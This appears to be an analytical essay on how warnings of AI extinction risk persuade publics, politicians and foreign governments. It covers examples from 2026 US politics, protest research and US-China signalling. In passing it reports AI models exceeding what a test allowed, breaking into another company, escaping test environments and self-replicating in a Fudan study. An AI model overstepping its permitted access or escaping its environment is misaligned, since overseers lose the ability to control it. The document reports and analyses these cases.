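Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who leads journalism at the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with tobacco companies in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). Kayser-Bril argues that tobacco companies fought regulation by asking for more research on current harms, whereas AI companies draw attention to possible future harms, which makes current ones such as discrimination and deepfakes look small. In this account, the focus on future harms also lets AI companies present themselves as the only people able to control what they have built. Kayser-Bril notes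 that even the nuclear industry has always played down the danger of its reactors.

Kayser-Bril takes part of the evidence from European politics. In 2023, Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months afterwards, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the European Union's AI law. Kayser-Bril also points out that Musk and other executives signed the March 2023 call for a pause but did not pause.

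The last point applies to Musk but not to Altman, Hassabis or Amodei, who are not on the pause letter's list of prominent signatories. The European example shows that a politician can talk about extinction and still oppose strict rules, but the talk may not have caused the opposition, since governments also had ordinary economic reasons to want lighter rules.

The charge also doesn't easily explain why people with nothing to sell, such as Hinton and Bengio, who do not run AI companies, give the same warning. Karanam reports that in RAI UK's survey, researchers in industry and academia were about equally unlikely to raise existential risk. If fear of extinction were mainly a sales pitch, one might expect researchers in industry to raise it more often. This is only indirect evidence about executives, who have more to gain from publicity than their staff do.

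Company leaders also express fear when they aren't addressing customers. Axios reporters privately asked almost every AI leader they met which risk worried them most, and almost all named someone using AI to make a deadly pathogen that spreads too quickly to stop (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026). A conversation with a journalist is not entirely private, but an executive who only wanted to advertise would have little reason to choose bioterrorism. The answers concern misuse, so they are weaker evidence about whether the same people sincerely fear loss of control.

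An executive can believe a warning and also profit from it, and neither fact shows whether the warning is true. Voters can learn more from what the company asks for. If it supports giving outside inspectors the power to delay its own next model, it is risking money on its warning. Voters have good reason to suspect a company that asks only for voluntary promises, or for rules that mainly burden smaller rivals.

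Campaigners who quote executives face this suspicion too. They can try to present the quotation as an admission that "even the people who sell it are afraid". The July script in the Engagious tests came close to this by stressing that the three men ran the companies, but conservatives were still unconvinced.

### Warnings that seem not to come true

Campaigners worry that people who have heard since 2023 that AI could end humanity may take the next warning less seriously because that hasn't happened.

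Evidence from other hazards is mixed. *Behavioral Fatigue*, a review of research on how people respond to disasters, describes many reports that people stop obeying evacuation orders for wildfires, hurricanes and mudslides after several false alarms. UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) similarly concludes that warnings about hazards with many false alarms prompt less action over time.

Tornadoes allow a closer test, because most American tornado warnings are false alarms and the share varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where false alarms were more common. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether residents of the south-eastern United States took shelter. Residents thought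 warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false alarm rate were unrelated to the real one, so the real rate could hardly have reduced their trust in warnings.

Failing to warn can damage trust more than warning too often. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano, with failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and Ontake in Japan. The feared eruption at La Soufrière did not happen, yet people later judged the evacuation justified, whereas the failures to warn brought lasting criticism. The paper argues that people lose trust fastest when they hear an alert as a yes-or-no prediction. It suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire services do with forest fire danger ratings.

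Warnings about AI are harder to keep credible than warnings about these hazards. A tornado warning expires within hours, and residents may see a real tornado the following year. Nobody can check a warning of human extinction against past cases. Even a correct warning will look like a false alarm if governments act on it and prevent the disaster.

Dates and probabilities make the problem more precise. Suppose a listener has equal confidence in two forecasters. One puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 50 per cent and the other puts it at 1 per cent. If nothing happens by then, the listener's confidence in the first should fall from 50 per cent to

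0.50 / (0.50 + 0.99) ≈ 34 per cent

If the first forecaster had said 10 per cent, it should fall only to

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 48 per cent

A few years without a catastrophe are therefore strong evidence against a confident forecast but almost none against a moderate one. Many listeners won't make this distinction, especially if headlines reported "10 per cent" as "scientist predicts the end of humanity".

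Another weakness of the numbers is that there are no past cases of superintelligence to base them on, as insurers base the chance of a house fire on records of past fires. Expert estimates of extinction risk are personal judgements, and they differ enormously. A campaigner who says "there is a 25 per cent chance" makes a judgement sound like a measurement, and will look foolish beside an equally qualified expert who says 1 per cent. Leaving numbers out is also a problem, because "a serious risk" could mean almost anything. A campaigner could instead say, "Many experts think the chance is at least one in twenty, and nobody knows how to calculate it." This is less striking, but the campaigner could defend it in a hostile interview.

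*Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) found that forecasts of climate catastrophe had a smaller presence online when they mentioned uncertainty, and that scientists mentioned it much more often than other people did. The public therefore tends to see the most confident forecasts, which are also the most likely to prove embarrassing later. Campaigners can partly make up for this by making smaller predictions that people can check within a year or two, such as that AI agents will escape from more test environments. If these come true, listeners have a better reason to take the larger warning seriously.

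### Comparisons with science fiction

After hearing about Hugging Face, the August participants named *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator*, *I, Robot* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. The script had already acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction or Hollywood, and Engagious thinks this gave people a familiar reference point. The acknowledgement may have helped, but it was in the same script as the incident, so the tests can't separate their effects.

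Campaigners probably can't avoid comparisons with science fiction. A Fortune reporter (2026) described the printed report of the incident as a "strange, stapled sci-fi novel". Brewer et al. suggest that science fiction, news coverage and conversations may reinforce one another in shaping opinion. If so, viewers who remember a fictional computer turning on its crew may more quickly grasp a news story about a disobedient AI.

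Films can also make a real danger easier to dismiss. Kayser-Bril accuses AI executives of relying more on images from *Terminator* and *The Matrix* than on facts, and a listener who expects an army of hateful robots will see nothing like it in a data centre. OpenAI's models went far beyond what was allowed in a test they were working on, but they showed no sign of hating anyone. The computer in *2001*, which kills astronauts who threaten its mission, is a closer match than the Terminator. A speaker who brings up a film would do better to describe the real case first, and can then say which part of the film resembles it.

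## Does public alarm change what governments do?

In September 2026, warnings about AI changed what American politicians said within days. By mid-November Congress still hadn't passed a major AI safety law, and the restrictions that voters approved directly were on data centres.

### How worry could become law

Campaigners hope that a warning will make people concerned, that some of those people will come to see the issue as a high priority and demand action from politicians, and that the politicians will then pass a law.

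Public alarm often fails to change policy because people don't make the issue a priority, as with the many Americans who worry about AI but rank it low. Even a measure with broad public support can fail to become law. After a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook school in 2012, about nine in ten Americans told pollsters they supported background checks on all gun buyers. In April 2013 a bill to extend the checks won 54 of the Senate's 100 votes and failed, because it needed 60. Most supporters of the checks had other priorities when they voted in elections, while many opponents cared about guns above all.

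Governments can also act before the public asks them to. In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. That was three months before the September alarm, so a measure that follows public alarm isn't necessarily a result of it.

### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September (Hajdari, 2026). He wrote on X that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by 2030. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that he left two months before his shares would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from raising Anthropic's value.

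Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as people intend, backed him publicly. In a post quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10 per cent "within the next decade". *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that he also judged current models to be low-risk. The estimate is his own, not a company calculation. It drew notice because he was still working on the problem at Anthropic.

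Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views in about a day. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with posts about two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about 1 million in two days.

All three posts made similar complaints, so the message alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon's audience was already angry with AI companies, because opposition to data centres had become a majority view in February and March. Lichtenberg's other explanation is an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not it is true. Hubinger's support and the summer's incidents, in which AI models broke out of tests, probably helped too.

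Politicians responded quickly. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Cruz's remark is striking because in 2025 he had negotiated over a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes the proposal's collapse.

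On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies and governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they shared his concerns. President Trump dismissed the warnings the next day and blamed unnamed "negative forces", according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He and House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China. On 14 September Trump wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

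David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told the company heads to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. He wrote that they did not need anyone's permission and had a selfish reason to slow down, since they could face huge lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Sacks is right that no law stops a company from slowing down, but the companies say that any company that does so alone will fall behind, so they want governments to make everyone slow down.

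Trump had been more open to restrictions in July, when he floated further controls on AI development after an OpenAI model went rogue, according to Semafor. The much larger alarm in September evidently did not persuade him to go further.

His administration did take some smaller steps in the following weeks. In October, six AI companies signed an accord with the White House, according to the Center for AI Safety. A new body called the Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting, commissioned a report on AI risks, including the control of models, and asked Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, to set up a system for reporting incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Michael publicly rejected the extinction warning, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon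 rejects it*.

### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm WilmerHale, lists them with 256 seats to 169 in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

Few voters chose a candidate mainly because of AI. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters could name any issue as the most important for their vote. Fewer than 0.5 per cent named AI or data centres, while 22 per cent named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 per cent picked AI as the country's most important problem, slightly more than picked education.

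Campaign staff nevertheless thought the subject could win votes. The Democratic campaign committee's suggested messages mentioned AI and data centres in almost half of the key House races. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising spending. Most advertisements on the topic attacked data centres, tax breaks and rich technology executives, although one in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction.

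A small group can decide a close race. Suppose 3 per cent of voters care about AI above everything else and would otherwise split evenly between two candidates. If one candidate's position on AI wins two-thirds of them, that candidate's lead grows by

0.03 × (2/3 − 1/3) = 0.01

or one percentage point. This would matter in a handful of seats, but not in a national landslide. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. The polls fit better with the view of Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, that AI added to worries about the economy and corruption which did decide votes.

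An election may change AI policy even if AI did not decide the result. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that would require tests and government approval for the most powerful models. That bill would be stronger than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas on chip exports, military uses and how companies test their models. WilmerHale sells advice on such investigations, so it has some reason to emphasise them, but they are a safer prediction than a law because a House majority can start them without the president.

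Passing a law is much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so with 55 seats the Democrats would have to win over five Republicans. Trump can also veto the bill (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, at least 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives would have to join them. Irwin and colleagues doubt that the Democrats will stay united. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a bill anyway, because he hates losing and the companies have begun to soften their opposition.

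### Industry-funded opposition

The AI industry's best-known campaign fund, Leading the Future, launched in 2025 to discourage politicians from regulating AI. It began with more than $100 million from the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. As a super PAC, it may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.

By mid-October the fund had spent only $28.4 million, including $8.2 million to oppose Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. According to Hashim and Irwin, Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after OpenAI staff objected, and the fund received no new donations in the third quarter. On election night it lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it had entered.

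The safety side had money too. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a safety group that shares its name with the London polling company. Another safety fund, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending. Anthropic was helping to fund a campaign for rules it would itself have to obey, which will strengthen some critics' suspicion that large companies want rules their rivals can't afford.

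The losses show that money could not easily make voters like AI in a year when they were angry about it. But election results are a poor measure of the industry's influence, because funds on both sides like to back candidates who would win anyway. Lobbying is also much less visible than campaign advertising, and lobbyists can weaken a bill's definitions or delay its deadlines long after voters have stopped paying attention. In one quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying, Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*.

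Industry groups also try to show public support. Transformer reported that Build American AI advertised a list of more than 500,000 supporters and had spent at least $500,000 on ads to build it, which is about a dollar a name. Such lists, from either side, give lawmakers better evidence of a group's budget than of how many constituents would change their vote.

### How much credit the warnings deserve

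Many things that happened in 2026 could pass for results of the extinction warnings. Most of them have another plausible cause.

| What happened | When | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Trump floated further controls on AI | July | OpenAI's models broke into another company |
| Senators and British politicians spoke of catastrophe or a superintelligence treaty | September | The same incident; anger at AI companies |
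| Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI | October | Harm to children |
| Voters restricted data centres | November | Electricity prices; local disputes over land |
| Democrats won Congress | November | The economy and the cost of living |

The events of September had the least influence on the data centre votes. Residents of more than 30 localities across nine states voted for bans, pauses or other limits, and *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) counts only one defeat among 41 measures. Most Americans had already turned against data centres by March, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes nationwide protests against them in July.

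These votes support part of Nate Soares's warning that campaigns on a substitute topic produce laws about that topic. A ban on data centres in one Florida town does not make a model safer, though it could slow AI development. Hashim quotes Goldman Sachs as telling investors that temporary bans might affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in US data centre capacity. Companies may build elsewhere instead, including in countries with weaker safety rules.

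The warnings most plausibly influenced the statements about extinction and superintelligence, since somebody angry about an electricity bill has no obvious reason to ask for a superintelligence treaty. But Coxon's resignation may not explain even these statements, because Hajdari reports that a push in Congress to ban superintelligence had begun before it. Researchers could count how often members of Congress mentioned extinction, data centres and chatbots each week. If only mentions of extinction jumped after 8 September, the resignation would be the most likely cause. If all three rose together from July, the incidents and the election campaign would explain more than the resignation.

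### Has the public now mobilised?

In 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues argued that extinction messages had not mobilised the public. Events the following autumn weaken that claim but don't overturn it. A warning about extinction can clearly attract enormous attention, and politicians from both parties can repeat it without embarrassment. But X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, whether or not the person reads it, and few voters ranked AI as their top issue two months later. Nobody has published figures on how many people called their representative about extinction.

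People who wanted to help may also not have known what to do. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon did not say what people should do. Research on fear appeals suggests that this is a serious omission.

The clearest mobilisation was inside the AI companies. In July, more than 1,100 employees signed a letter asking the US government to support ways to "deliberately pace" AI development, and the number of signatories later grew to about 1,400. Staff at OpenAI pushed their president to withdraw his political donation, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic gave money to safety campaigns. AI company employees are a tiny part of the electorate, but their employers depend on them and journalists take their warnings seriously. The 2025 argument was about winning over ordinary voters and included little about pressure from employees.

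### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 the American television network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and the nearby town of Lawrence. About 100 million people watched. Trippenbach and colleagues count the film as a success in changing opinion, but surveys from the time suggest a weaker effect.

*Before and After The Day After* (William Adams and colleagues, 1986) compared national samples interviewed shortly before and just after the film was broadcast, and found very little change in people's views on nuclear war and defence policy. *The Day After: The Impact of a Media Event* (Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak, 1985) reviewed several studies and found that the film made people think more about nuclear war without greatly changing their positions on policy.

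One reason may be that most Americans already feared nuclear war. Around a million people had marched in New York in June 1982 for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and the House of Representatives had passed a freeze resolution in May 1983. Surveys taken straight after a broadcast would also miss slower effects. The film had so much publicity that even people who did not watch it had heard its message, which makes them a poor comparison group.

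President Ronald Reagan saw the film at Camp David on 10 October, before the public. He wrote in his diary that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". He concluded in the same entry that the country must do all it can to have a deterrent and to prevent a nuclear war. Shortly before the broadcast, he wrote that his administration would present the film as a reason to continue its policy. The United States began deploying new nuclear missiles in West Germany the week of the broadcast.

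Four years later, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated missiles of this kind. The film's director, Nicholas Meyer, has since denied the popular story that Reagan sent him a telegram crediting the film with a part in the agreement.

Other events pushed Reagan in the same direction. A Pentagon briefing that autumn on nuclear war plans disturbed him, and he learned that a NATO exercise in November might have frightened Soviet leaders. He had said in April 1982, long before he saw the film, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. The diary is good evidence that the film moved him, but not that it changed his policy. A frightening message can deeply affect a leader who then uses it to justify existing policy.

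### Briefing lawmakers directly

Some campaigners go straight to politicians. ControlAI recruited 120 lawmakers to its campaign, a good result for a small group working on an unfamiliar subject. But lawmakers risk little by making a public statement, especially if they are outside the government and won't have to negotiate the ban or explain its economic cost. A better measure would be how many supporters later propose amendments, question ministers or vote against their own party. The British calls for a treaty and for a ban on "out-of-control" models in September 2026 resemble what ControlAI had been asking for. Its briefings may have prepared politicians to respond quickly, but those politicians had also just seen the news, which may have prompted the calls.

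Experiments on other issues give mixed evidence on whether lobbying sways legislators. In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) randomly chose which Michigan legislators would receive calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2024) ran four experiments on direct lobbying by advocacy groups in two state legislatures and found no detectable effect on legislators' support.

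The two results suggest that ControlAI's briefings would work better if voters also called, because a lawmaker convinced by the argument still has to decide whether acting on it is worth the political risk. They don't prove that constituents persuade better than professionals, since they concern different bills and places.

### Disruptive protest

Other activists try to force the issue into the news. In 2025 a protester went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices, and others have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's. More moderate campaigners worry that these tactics will make everyone who warns about AI look unreasonable.

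Experiments show that disruptive tactics usually make the protesters themselves less popular. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which participants received descriptions of protests by several movements. People supported a movement less when its members blocked a road or damaged property than when they protested peacefully. Participants also saw the disruptive protesters as less moral and identified with them less.

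Radical tactics by one group can increase support for more moderate groups in the same movement. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two experiments with 2,772 people on animal rights and climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a group that used radical tactics, because the moderate group seemed more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect. If the result carries over to AI, a group that demands a worldwide ban on superintelligence without using radical tactics won't necessarily make a demand for safety tests seem more reasonable.

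A study of a real protest found a similar pattern. In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50 to 53 per cent, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The whole country saw the same news, so the study had no proper comparison group, and something else may have caused part of this small rise.

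Violent protest is much riskier than peaceful protest. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow compared voting in American counties near different kinds of protest by Black activists in the 1960s. White voters near peaceful protests moved towards the Democrats, while those near violent protests moved away, possibly enough to decide the 1968 presidential election.

None of these studies concerned AI. Moderate groups also benefit only if people can tell them apart from the radicals, and most voters could not name an AI safety organisation. A driver stuck behind a blockade may conclude that "the AI people" are extremists. Moderate campaigners would therefore gain more from a disruptive protest if the public already knew who they were and what they wanted.

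## How can a foreign government be convinced that the danger is real?

A foreign government has more reason to believe a warning about AI if its own scientists can check the evidence, or if the country giving the warning makes a sacrifice it would avoid if it were bluffing. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to discuss AI risks and to alert each other to serious incidents, but they announced no limits on their own AI development.

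### Why a rival's warning persuades so little

A voter who hears that AI could escape human control may wonder whether the speaker is exaggerating. A government that hears this from a rival also has to wonder whether the rival just wants it to slow down and fall behind.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose China's leaders think there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real, and the United States then warns them about it. They believe the Americans would give this warning 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real, and 60 per cent of the time if it were not, because a slower China would suit the United States either way.

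Imagine 1,000 situations like this. The danger is real in 100 of them, and the Americans warn in 90 of those. In the other 900 the danger is not real, but the Americans still warn in 540. The share of warnings that concern a real danger is

90 / (90 + 540) ≈ 14 per cent

So the warning should raise the Chinese leaders' belief only from 10 to 14 per cent. A more eloquent warning would hardly help, since someone who was bluffing could be just as eloquent.

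Now suppose the warning comes with an expensive step, such as halting the largest American training runs and letting Chinese inspectors confirm it. The Chinese leaders expect to see this 90 per cent of the time if the danger is real, but only 5 per cent of the time if it is not. The calculation becomes

90 / (90 + 45) ≈ 67 per cent

Political scientists call such a step a costly signal. It works because a bluffer would rarely take it.

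The 90 per cent is a high estimate, because even a frightened government might refuse to halt its own laboratories. If such a government would halt them only 30 per cent of the time, a halt would still raise belief to 40 per cent, far higher than the warning alone would.

A costly signal also shows only that the sender is sincere, and sincere people can be wrong. If American leaders often became alarmed without good reason, they might send such a signal 30 per cent of the time even when the danger was not real. The Chinese leaders' belief in the danger would then rise only to 25 per cent. To become more confident, they would need evidence they could check themselves.

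### Which steps would be convincing?

The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A government can sink costs, which means accepting a loss immediately, or tie its hands, which means arranging to suffer one later if it breaks its word. For example, a country sinks costs by canceling a training run, and ties its hands when its president publicly promises to admit inspectors, because turning them away would then be humiliating.

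The ideal signal would require little sacrifice from a sincere country but a large one from a country that is bluffing. An offer of mutual inspections fits this better than a unilateral halt in development, which could leave a sincere country behind too. A government that really fears AI gives up little by letting inspectors count its chips if its rival does the same, whereas a government that plans to race ahead in secret would have to abandon the plan. However, even a sincere government would hesitate, because inspectors might steal designs.

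ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic and Sam Altman scaled back development at OpenAI. Slowing down costs a company money, so it should be more convincing than another open letter. But officials in Beijing have no way to confirm what happens inside an American data centre. In the same announcement, Amodei warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead and endanger US national security. President Trump told reporters that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins." A Chinese official judging what Americans believe would reasonably give more weight to the president than to two company heads.

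A foreign government can overcome much of this suspicion if it can reproduce the evidence itself. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two AI models the tools to copy themselves onto the computer they were running on, and told them to do it. Alibaba's model succeeded in 90 per cent of trials and Meta's in 50 per cent. Because the models had been given tools and instructions, the test shows little about whether AI would try to escape by itself. But a Chinese official can't easily dismiss it as an American trick, because Chinese scientists ran the test and a Chinese model did best. American laboratories could similarly share instructions that let Chinese researchers reproduce the Americans' most worrying tests, as long as the instructions did not also show how to build a more dangerous model.

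### Do chip controls weaken the message in Beijing?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the Commerce Department tightened the rules again on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The new rules also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. After the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

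A Chinese official could easily conclude that Washington considers AI dangerous mainly in Chinese hands. Suppose the controls convince the Chinese leaders in the invented example that the Americans would warn them 85 per cent of the time even without a real danger. The warning would then raise their belief only to

90 / (90 + 765) ≈ 11 per cent

which is barely above the 10 per cent they started with.

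Chinese officials connect US chip controls to talks on AI. At the two governments' first talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegation strongly objected to the controls, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the November restrictions among the threats to the improvement in relations. The restrictions did not stop Xi from calling for cooperation on AI safety in Shenzhen, but whether they made him less likely to believe American warnings is unknown.

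A Chinese official learns little from American export controls on chips about whether Washington fears AI itself, because a government that only wanted to win would restrict chips too. Supporters can argue that the controls show sincerity, since a country that feared a technology would hardly sell a rival the means of building it. The controls also cost American chipmakers sales. Still, the official would learn much more from limits on American laboratories.

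MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend keeping export controls out of the talks and discussing only shared technical risks, such as cyberattacks and help with weapons. This could stop an argument about chips from ending the talks, but it would leave the main reason for Chinese suspicion in place.

A bolder approach would be to relax the export controls on chips for Chinese data centres that admitted inspectors. The United States would be giving up some of its advantage, which would make the offer persuasive. But China would have to want the chips on offer. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200s, the best Nvidia chips they may buy with a licence, because China is trying to develop its own.

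### How Chinese officials and scientists describe the danger

Chinese leaders already talk about loss of control. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, called for AI to remain under human control. It also opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, an obvious reference to American policy. Chinese official writing often discusses the danger from AI alongside the unfairness of American restrictions.

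Some Chinese documents describe the danger much as Western researchers do. In September 2024 a national standards committee published the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which includes the risk that AI could acquire resources by itself, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. A second version a year later gave loss of control more prominence.

However, translation can hide differences in what people mean by AI safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it for political stability as well as for accidents. When a Chinese text calls for AI *anquan*, the writer may be thinking of a system that escapes human control, a foreign cyberattack or a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party. China requires companies to have many public chatbots assessed before release. These assessments cost the companies money, but much of the work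 concerns political content, so they are weak evidence that the government fears losing control of AI.

Chinese leaders also tend to present safety as a way to develop AI faster. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said that a driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the party's leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems to give early warning and respond to emergencies. At the same session he urged China to become self-reliant in advanced chips. American officials who want faster development and better testing could agree with nearly all of this, unlike American campaigners who want development to stop.

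Several senior Chinese scientists have publicly warned of catastrophic risks from AI. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, joined Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton in writing *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), which warns of an irreversible loss of human control. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction. These scientists chose to speak out, so their views don't show what most Chinese researchers think.

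*China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, traces how concerns about AI safety spread from scientists to official documents in China. Someone trying to persuade Beijing therefore doesn't need to introduce the idea that AI could escape control. It is harder to convince Chinese leaders that the danger is near and serious enough to justify giving something up, and it isn't clear from their public statements how close they are to believing that.

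### What summits and scientific reports have produced

Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023. The United States and China both accepted the closing statement at only two of them.

| Summit | What came out of it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "catastrophic" harm | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A ministers' statement on severe risks; safety promises from 16 companies | Signed | Did not sign |
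| Paris, February 2025 | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A broad, voluntary declaration on AI's benefits and trustworthiness | Endorsed | Endorsed |

The Bletchley declaration is still the clearest joint acknowledgement of catastrophic risk by the two governments. Signing it required almost nothing of them, so it is weak evidence of what they believed. But it gives diplomats an agreed sentence to quote when a minister calls the danger science fiction. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments, including one from China, Zhipu AI, promised to publish plans for managing severe risks.

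After the Seoul summit, the AI summits focused less on catastrophe and more on economic growth and access to AI. At the Paris summit, US Vice-President JD Vance told the other governments that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. A host that wants many governments to sign a declaration has to choose words they can all accept, and governments agree more easily about benefits than about limits.

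The *International AI Safety Report* gives governments a shared account of the evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe disagreements among experts and do not recommend policies, so a government can accept the findings without committing to any policy. China, unlike the United States, helped choose the advisers for the 2026 edition, so a Chinese official can cite it without relying on the US government.

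The United Nations now has a similar panel, with 40 members from every UN region (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Bengio leads it with the journalist Maria Ressa. In its first report, in July 2026, the panel argued that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act. Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

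Experts at a private meeting later that month thought international discussions of AI risk were converging, partly because of these two reports. This is encouraging, but the published summary doesn't name the speakers, and governments can describe a risk in the same words without acting on it.

All 193 UN member states could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. In the consultations beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help for countries to use and develop AI) first. Most other groups put safety first. A minister from a country with few data centres may suspect that a call to restrict AI is a way for rich countries to keep it for themselves, a suspicion similar to the one between Washington and Beijing. Campaigners may therefore be more likely to convince these governments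 if they combine the warning with an offer, such as access to safe models or a role in testing them.

### Unofficial talks between scientists

In unofficial talks, known as Track II dialogues, scientists can sometimes discuss subjects that diplomats can't, because their statements don't commit a government. The best-known Track II dialogue on catastrophic AI risk is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Bengio, Yao and other senior scientists have met since October 2023.

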